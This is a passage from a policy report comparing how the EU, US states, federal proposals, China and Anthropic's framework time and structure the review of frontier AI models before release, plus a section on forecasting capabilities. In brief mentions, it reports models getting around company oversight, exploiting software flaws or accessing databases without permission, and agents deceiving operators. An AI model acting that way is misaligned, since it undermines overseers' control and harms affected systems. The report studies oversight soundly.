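The office may also be understaffed. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole, even though they assumed only five to 15 companies would have these duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the office stays small, it will probably have to read only a few Model Reports closely and take the rest largely on trust.

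### Three American states, one deadline

California, New York and Illinois define their main duty in almost the same words. A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's release date, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Only large developers, which all three laws define by the same revenue threshold, must also include summaries of their risk assessments.

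This wording sets a deadline for the report but no minimum time for the testing behind it. A large developer could finish training on Monday, run automated tests overnight, and publish the results with the model on Tuesday. It would comply as long as the report was truthful and its own safety framework promised nothing more. More likely, a company that planned four weeks of tests would cut them to two because a competitor had just released something better.

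A large developer's duty to follow its own framework limits this to some extent. A company that has promised four weeks of testing can't skip two of them, but it can change the promise. All three laws give a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, so it could shorten its tests, release the model and explain the change afterwards. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to publish changes to testing commitments before relying on them.

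New York came closest to a stricter rule. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But Hochul had already negotiated a replacement, and Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY RAISE Act* based its advice to companies on that text. She signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amended duties, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), do not include this ban. They follow California's almost line by line, but a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while a California framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" it.

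New York and Illinois have one rule that resembles a licence. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Illinois has the same rule, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day a statement is missing. The Illinois statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company can file it without having tested any model.

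Illinois's more important new requirement is a yearly audit by an outside firm. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors see unredacted documents and report on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including its own framework. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. This should make it riskier for developers to promise tests and not run them. But the audit doesn't have to come before any particular release, and a company with an undemanding framework could pass it easily.

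The Illinois dates also do not seem to line up. The duty to publish a transparency report has no separate start date, so it presumably begins with the rest of the act on January 1, 2027. For large developers, that report must summarise risk assessments conducted under their framework, which Illinois does not require them to have until January 1, 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates the framework and the audit to 2028 in its comparison of the three laws and gives no separate date for the reports. The gap may not matter much in practice, because a large developer will already have a framework for California, but it would matter if a court had to decide what Illinois required of a company in 2027.

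State penalties are small compared with European ones. California's maximum is $1 million, and New York and Illinois can charge up to $3 million for repeat violations. For a company with billions in revenue, a few weeks' head start on a competitor could be worth more than that, so compliance depends heavily on companies caring about their reputations.

### Use inside the company before release

A model can cause harm before any customer can use it. Employees may let it write and run code on the company's own systems or use it to help build its successor, and someone may steal it. Current laws are much less strict about these risks than California's vetoed SB 1047 would have been.

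SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, a term the law doesn't define. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) requires the state to agree to any different schedule.

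A quarterly summary can easily arrive after a model's release. If the developer of the larger version of the example model sends a summary on day 179, starts using the finished model across the company on day 180 and releases it on day 240, the next summary isn't due until about day 270. The state would then get its first official account of the two months of internal use a month after the public could buy the model. The public would not see the summary, because all three states exempt these documents from their public records laws.

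The European Code's written commitments go further. Signatories commit not to develop, use or sell a model unless they find its risks acceptable, and "use" includes their own internal use. But they don't have to complete the full assessment until the model goes on the market. Before that, they run lighter tests at points they choose, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or when they decide to give more people access. A company could make its first company-wide rollout one of those points, but the Code doesn't require it.

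### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has applied only since January, so there is still little evidence of how well it works. Ziosi and colleagues published the best review so far in November 2026, about a year after the law passed. They describe risks that were hypothetical a year earlier and are now documented, such as models that exploited unknown software flaws they had found or accessed outside databases without permission. They also credit SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. CSIS sees the same approach in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts.

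Copying shows that legislators find the law politically acceptable, but not that it has led anyone to test a model more carefully. That effect would be hard to establish, since a good safety report from 2026 might have appeared without the law. The legislature itself found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

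Ziosi and colleagues also list basic questions that are still open: which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They want California to strengthen the system of outside evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The first official figures are due after January 1, 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start producing yearly anonymised reports on incidents and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees.

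Commentators disagree more sharply about whether the state can check what companies tell it. Ziosi and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify" and say it empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) counters that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This criticism seems right for the period before release. The state gets incident reports, confidential summaries and tips from protected employees, which may eventually reveal a false statement, but none of these lets an official examine a model, or even the full test results, before release.

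### China and South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is closer to the Western laws. Developers of models above a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life, and report to the science ministry on what they have done. The act doesn't tie this work to a release date. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

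China regulates AI services offered to the public, so its requirements apply regardless of training compute and do not cover models that a company uses only internally. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service could sway public opinion. The provider assesses the service itself or hires someone else to do so. Provincial officials review the filing and may try out the service before the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, adds it to the register.

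The Chinese system has numerical pass marks, unlike any of the Western laws. They come from TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025, is based on that document.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
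| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The last two rows are a sensible pair because the limit on unnecessary refusals stops a provider from passing the refusal test with a model that refuses almost everything. Fixed samples and marks also let a provider run the whole set before applying and estimate its results.

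The tests mostly measure whether the content is acceptable to the Chinese state. The standard's 31 categories include threats to socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of privacy. A model could score full marks and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The standard shows that a government can set pass marks for a pre-release test, but it offers little help in choosing them for the dangers that the European and American laws address.

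China's rules on registering algorithms give a provider ten working days after launch to file, and give officials 30 working days to register a complete application or explain why they will not. The separate Interim Measures set no comparable deadline for reviewing a generative AI service before launch, so a provider facing a long review has no date after which it can launch without an answer.

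## Fixed review periods in United States policy and bills

The American state laws that require assessments before release don't set a fixed review period. Federal proposals since May 2026 have included periods ranging from 14 to 90 days, but none is binding yet. Two of these periods come from bills by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and the others come from the development of a single executive order.

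| Source of the figure | Calendar days | Working days | What the period comes before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some companies' request, May 2026 | 14 | 10 | Wider release |
| Warner's Secure AI Development Act | 21 | 15 | Entry into commerce |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 | 20 to 22 | Release to trusted partners |
| Warner's AI Risk Management and Security Act | 45 | 31 to 33 | Release |
| Draft executive order, May 2026 | Up to 90 | 64 or 65 | Wider release |

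The working-day counts exclude weekends but not public holidays. The EU's Code of Practice gives at least 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. By that standard, review periods of 14 and 21 calendar days are too short, and 30 is just enough if nothing goes wrong.

### The 30 days in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on June 2. Its review process is only about hacking, so it would not cover a model that was alarmingly good at biology but mediocre at hacking. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, sets that threshold after consulting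 other officials.

Because the benchmark is classified, a developer has to ask whether its model qualifies. The order lets it ask while the model is still in development.

The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. News reports often leave out this partner stage. Newsday (2026), for example, carried a report that described up to a month of vetting before public release. Under the order's wording, public release comes later than that because the partners get the model first, and the order sets no length for the partner stage.

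The company in the previous section finished training on day 180 and planned a public release on day 240. To have the model for four weeks before release, its partners would need it by day 212, so a full 30 days for the government would have to start by day 182, two days after training ended. Without the partner stage, the government's 30 days would presumably start on day 210.

The rule's 30-day period comes before partners get access, so for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, it would have started at least 93 days before the public release. Anthropic's partners had that model for at least 63 days before the public version came out. Reviewers could have learned a great deal in those 93 days, but only if the government had kept its access while partners were using the model, which the order doesn't guarantee.

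The order says "up to" 30 days, which sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would still be using the process as described. The order doesn't require the government to reach a verdict or write a report by the end of the period, and the developer can go ahead without an answer.

Under Section 3(c), this part of the order can't be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. But it doesn't restrict powers that officials hold under other laws, and they used one ten days later. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. The controls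 lasted 18 days. On June 26, OpenAI limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration.

A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for review would surely consider both episodes. Review is voluntary under the order, but declining may carry a risk not stated in the order.

### How 90 days became 30

Trump had been due to sign an earlier version on May 21. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a leaked draft that would have let companies give the government access up to 90 days before wider release. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House called off the signing after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight. Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over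 China.

The order he signed 12 days later was almost the same. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences: the order gave the Commerce Secretary a larger role and cut the review period from 90 days to 30. BGR added that some industry officials had wanted 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm, called the result a minor win for the tech industry.

The order includes no reason for choosing 30 days, and BGR reports the 14-day figure without any reasoning from the companies. The 30-day period looks like a compromise between people who wanted more time and people who wanted less.

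The draft's stated purpose, which Gizmodo quotes as to "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure" and the signed order keeps, suggests a way to choose the length of the review period. Someone could estimate how long hospitals, banks and utilities need to find and repair the flaws that a new model can exploit. The nearest thing to evidence is the 90 days that Anthropic allowed itself before reporting on Project Glasswing, its scheme for sharing Mythos Preview with software makers, but that was one company's choice, not a measurement. Most of the repairs would also happen in the partner stage, which has no set length.

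### The unpublished framework

Several agencies were to draw up a framework with developers by August 1, setting out the details of the review. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was finished. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework is supposed to cover which partners get early access and how the government protects a model while the government has access to it, including confidentiality, security against insiders and intellectual property.

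Officials went through the framework with companies the next day, and those present agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework, so companies that weren't invited don't know what it requires.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that officials at the meetings encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release, rather than early versions. This should make the results more accurate, because findings from an unfinished model may not apply to the final one. But it is hard to combine with a 30-day review followed by a partner stage. If a company finishes its safeguards two weeks before launch, it can't give reviewers a full month with the final version unless it delays the launch.

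Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under freedom of information law on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the information could be out of date within weeks, as each new model passes through a process that outsiders cannot examine. The group wants the text of the framework, the terms, the names of participants and the criteria for choosing partners, but not the classified benchmark. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

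Twenty-eight organisations made a similar request in a September 9 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. They also wanted Congress to see the framework before writing its own rules.

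The secrecy makes it hard to judge the figures in the table. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has ever given the government the full 30 days, which tests reviewers finished or whether a result changed a release. Officials ought to have some idea of how long a review takes, since CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). But in June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings (Sen. Ted Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The start and finish dates of those evaluations, even without details about the models, would be a better basis for a review period than anything now public.

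### The September accord

The White House moved towards self-regulation in the autumn. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promised four things:

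- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing
- an independent committee of the board to receive their reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord has no review period, and the promised audits cover a company's controls, not each new model. An auditor could therefore approve a company's controls in March without examining the model it released in April. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The accord states that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

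The White House announced deadlines two months later, on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. A company can meet the December deadline before any audit has begun. That deadline also falls a month before the one for the standards, which the auditor would presumably check.

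A government task force that Trump announced on October 4 is meant to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around February 1, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, has said the government won't just wait for companies to report that they have done their work. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance. This is closer to financial auditing than to a review of each product. It is a reasonable way to check whether a company keeps its promises, but it is less useful for finding out what a particular new model can do.

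### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a stricter proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), in September 2025. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up its testing programme, but it doesn't limit the time for reviewing a model.

According to Legisletter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill would require anyone developing a system with more than 10^26 operations of training compute to join the programme and hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and weights. It would ban anyone from deploying such a system without complying, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. The tests would include attempts, at least as good as those of real attackers, to get round the model's safeguards.

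To deploy a model, a developer has to take part in the review but doesn't have to pass it. Without a time limit, though, the developer couldn't be sure when it had done enough. If the department kept asking for more material, the developer would have to keep supplying it or risk the fine. Reviewers could take as long as they needed, so developers would have no date to plan around.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) opens by citing risks to national security, public safety, civil liberties and jobs. These are reasons to test advanced models, but they don't help determine how long the testing should take. The same is true of most of what supporters of the other bills have said.

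### Warner's 21 days and 45 days

Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), introduced in the U.S. Senate on July 21, 2026, would require a developer to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before putting it on the market. Access would include the weights and any software needed to run the model, so the NSA could test it on its own computers.

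The bill covers models based on their capabilities, not their training compute. A new board of officials and outside experts would decide which abilities pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The bill also covers models that someone "could" modify to have those abilities. That might be a great many models, depending on how much modification the board considers.

The developer wouldn't need approval or have to act on the NSA's findings. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that the bill also doesn't specify what happens if the tests are unfinished after 21 days. Since nothing in the bill makes release depend on the results, the developer could presumably release the model anyway. OpenAI's proposal for mandatory CAISI testing would explicitly allow this.

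Warner's bill would also require more to be done in its 21 days than the executive order does in its 30. The bill would let operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that write their software, try out a model in a secure NSA facility before its public release. Under the order, partners get their turn after the government, whereas under the bill both would have to fit into the same three weeks unless the developer hands the model over early.

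The penalties need redrafting. A developer that failed to give access would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model was available without the NSA's security guidance, so the fine would depend partly on how fast the NSA wrote that guidance. The minimum is also low, since a company with $5 billion in yearly revenue takes in nearly $14 million a day.

Before enforcing the law, the Attorney General would have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and provide the NSA with access to it. A company could withdraw a model it sells as an online service, but not one whose weights it has published. The bill's remedy therefore wouldn't work for models with published weights, which most need checking before release.

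California's law applies to a "new or substantially modified" model, but Warner's bill doesn't specify when a changed model counts as a new one. If every update counted, a company that improved its model monthly would spend most of the year in a waiting period. If none did, a company could release a weak version after 21 days and later a much stronger one without notice.

The section of the bill that creates the 21-day period gives no reason for that length. Warner has said more about why a law is needed. In their August letter, he and four other Democratic senators argued that case-by-case decisions such as the June shutdown would push customers towards Chinese models, and that companies needed public, predictable rules. That is a good argument for a fixed period, which companies can plan for more easily than a surprise, but it supports 14 or 45 days equally well.

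Warner's other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, provided for access 45 days before release, more than twice as long. Opponents blocked it on September 29, the day of the White House accord. Neither period seems to be based on evidence of how long the tests take.

### Oversight without a countdown

The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, has no fixed review period. It grew out of a longer draft called the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report would cover the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Like the state laws, the bill sets a deadline for the report but no minimum time for the work behind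 it.

The largest developers would also have to retain an IVO, one of the bill's licensed private assessors. Rep. Trahan's office describes the IVO's work as ongoing. The IVO would assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequately reduced catastrophic risk, and could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue an emergency order.

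An assessor with continuous access would already know the company's tests and could follow a model through training, so it would need less time with the final version than one that arrives 21 days before launch. But the section-by-section summary doesn't require the IVO to finish examining a new model before its release. The 72 hours start only once the IVO has reached a conclusion, and a company could release a model while its assessor was still reading the results. A short minimum period with the finished model would fix this while keeping the benefits of continuous access.

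Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, favours continuous testing too. Her October 7 framework, which has no legislative text yet, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, set safety standards. Government and outside testers would then check models against them. A committee aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that work on biological and nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be better placed to check whether AI agents deceive their operators. A review divided this way would take as long as the slower group needed.

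### Anthropic's framework

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, is the most detailed proposal for blocking a release, and Anthropic would itself have to comply with it. It would cover developers whose models need more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. The spending threshold would bring in well-funded laboratories with no product, which fall outside the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties.

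These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. A government agency could then act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer had not completed or published the required documents.
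- The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

Giving an evaluator too little time would be a violation in itself, even with no set number of days. This suits the work better than a fixed period, because a model that resembles its predecessor may need a week and a very different one may need three months. However, it is harder to enforce. A company and its evaluator could disagree about what was "sufficient", and an evaluator that wanted to keep its client might not complain. The framework's suggestions for reducing this commercial pressure include pooled funding and randomly assigning evaluators to developers.

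The agency's power to block releases is limited because developers don't have to wait for it to clear each one. The penalties Anthropic lists are fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. A company that rushed its evaluator could have its model on sale before the agency noticed, and the ban would then apply to its next model. The ban is a deterrent, probably a strong one for a company that releases models every few months, but it wouldn't stop the first dangerous release.

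Anthropic suggests several ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to go to court to impose a remedy, and it might be able to act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of a model's risk. Anthropic acknowledges its uncertainty and presents the blocking power as a set of options. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it already does much of what it recommends and some of its competitors do less.

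### The case against a power to block

The administration's main objection is competition with China. Kupor argued in October that a broad slowdown wouldn't stop other countries from advancing. This is a strong argument against a long halt to development, but a weaker one against a review period. A company that releases four models a year and waits 30 days before each one still releases four models a year. Each comes out a month later, but the delay doesn't build up. It would also be shorter if the review ran alongside work the company was already doing, such as finishing its safeguards. A 90-day wait would be harder to manage, because the company would often have its next model nearly ready before it could sell the last one.

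Officials might also use a review to punish companies they dislike. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised this concern about the order's provision for choosing trusted partners, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The article mentions that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Anthropic was challenging in court. Secret rules make such abuse easier. Warner's demand for a public framework and Anthropic's proposals for equal treatment and court review partly address this concern. They seem better than having no process, since the June shutdown happened without one.

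Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, is less opposed to oversight than the White House is. He wants "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety and a federal standard to replace what he calls a patchwork of state laws. In September, he was negotiating a bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. CNA reported that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts on testing. Part of the bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

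A court challenge would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would also add a stage with its own timetable. If a court could suspend a block while it heard the case, the model might be on sale for months before a ruling. Otherwise, a company with a safe model might have to wait months to release it. A bill that gives the reviewer 30 days but sets no deadline for the court therefore limits only part of the time a release can take.

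Little of this is likely to become law soon. King & Spalding thought in July that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their existing form before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

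## Predicting capabilities before training is finished

Several legal dates fall before anyone can test the finished model. The company in the European example must submit its notice by day −16 but finishes training on day 180, so if it argues in the notice that its model is an exception, the only benchmark results it can offer are forecasts. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can ask during development whether its model will be covered. Reviewers also need forecasts, because a team with 30 days to examine a model can't spend 20 of them building a simulated network or recruiting biologists. It has to decide months earlier which tests to prepare.

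Forecasters usually start with training compute and estimate how well the model will predict text, then how it will score on benchmarks, and finally what someone could do with it. The last estimate matters most for legally required screening, but it is much less accurate than the early ones.

### From compute to loss

While a language model trains, it repeatedly guesses the next token in a text. Its loss measures how wrong those guesses are on average. A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the training run. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, quote a widely used version:

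loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants, which a developer can estimate by training a series of small models and measuring the loss of each. E is the part of the loss that training cannot remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. The developer in the example can use the formula to predict the loss for 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens before reserving any chips.

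*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, treats average loss as predictable before training. It warns that such predictions fail for individual capabilities, some of which appear suddenly. One reason is that loss is an average over every kind of text. Code that exploits a flaw in a web browser is a tiny share of that text, so a model could get much better at writing it with almost no change in its loss.

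### From loss to a benchmark score

Researchers often predict a particular skill in two steps. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes using compute to predict a model's loss on a task, then using that loss to predict its accuracy. In a typical experiment, researchers fit the curves to models with 190 million to one billion parameters and check them against a model with 13 billion.

Studies disagree about how well scaling laws predict performance on specific tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. However, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks is predictable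 from the training budget alone. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier scores. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard scaling law.

Even when the average error is only two to four points, the error on one task can be very large, and a safety reviewer may care only about that task. The same paper notes that some skills improve steadily with scale, while others level off or get worse.

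Sudden jumps in capability are the hardest to predict, and the scoring method causes some of them. For example, the British AI Security Institute built a simulated attack with 32 steps. If we simplify by assuming that a model has the same independent chance of getting each step right, it would complete the whole attack in about 3% of attempts at 90% per step, 19% at 95%, and 72% at 99%. A tester who recorded only complete attacks would see a sudden jump, but could have predicted it by also counting the steps completed in each attempt. Reviewers should therefore ask developers for partial scores.

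Extrapolating from small models' scores doesn't help when those scores are all zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) adds hints to the questions so that weak models get some of them right. It fits one curve to compute and hint strength, then uses the no-hint part to predict the scores of larger models left out of the fit. Another method, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits to Snell and colleagues, fine-tunes small models on the task so that the skill appears earlier. It can predict whether a skill will have emerged in models trained with up to four times more compute, which is about 10 to 12 months' warning at the rate frontier training runs have been growing. To predict a dangerous skill this way, though, the developer would have to train small models to perform it.

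### Learning from other companies' models

A regulator can't train a series of small models for every developer, but it can look for patterns in the published scores of existing models, a method called observational scaling.

In the largest recent test, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each level of training compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models would exceed, as a rough ceiling on what developers could achieve with that much compute. They then checked these ceilings against models released in the following months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

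This is encouraging, but less so for a frontier model. The two-point figure describes how often models exceeded the ceiling, not how closely anyone could predict a given model's score. The checks also covered only levels of compute already in the earlier data, so they didn't include a model trained with more compute than any before it, which is the kind a reviewer most needs to know about.

The best achievable scores in mathematics also kept rising. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could achieve on a set of hard problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. A forecast based on the early models would have been far too low. If training methods improved as quickly for some dangerous skill, a small model could acquire it without more compute.

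Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting the best models' benchmark scores, using 38 models with known results. The most accurate predicted a general capability score from the release date, then predicted the benchmark score from that. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for the equivalent based on compute and 19.7 for the worst of the six. Release date probably does better than compute because it reflects improvements in methods as well as bigger training runs. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so errors a year ahead could be much larger.

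Any such forecast also has to specify elicitation, meaning the tools and methods used to draw out the model's abilities. In the same study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of a set of software problems with simple tools and 62.2% with the best public setup. That gap is more than three times the typical error of the best forecasting method.

### Extending a trend line

Most benchmarks eventually stop being useful because the best models get nearly everything right. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure without a fixed maximum. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sorts tasks by how long they take people, then fits a curve to a model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its success rate on that curve is 50%. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and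 cybersecurity.

Suppose that at the end of December 2025 a reviewer wanted to know what tasks to prepare for a model due a year later. The best model METR had then measured was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The trend formula is:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(months ahead / doubling time in months)

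METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for more recent models. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 at the slower rate and 10.8 at the faster one.

The starting value is uncertain too. METR's upper limit for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to having too few long tasks. The table assumes a narrower range, from half to twice the measured value.

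| Horizon in December 2025 | A year later, doubling every 7 months | A year later, doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 hours (half the measured value) | 8 hours | 26 hours |
| 4.8 hours (as measured) | 16 hours | 52 hours |
| 9.6 hours (twice the measured value) | 32 hours | 104 hours |

The forecast ranges from one working day to more than two and a half working weeks. From this, the reviewer can tell that they should start building longer tasks, but not how long to make them. The forecast would also be difficult to check afterwards, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and all but one of the figures in the table are 16 hours or more.

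Changing the test can also change the measured trend. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models on the old and new versions of METR's test and found that differences between models were about 1.2 times as large on the new version, measured on a logarithmic scale. A seven-month doubling time on the old version would become about 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the models. A law that refers to a time horizon would therefore need to name the test version. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale, so the trend can still be measured after any one test becomes too easy. However, it describes its own three-year forecast as naive.

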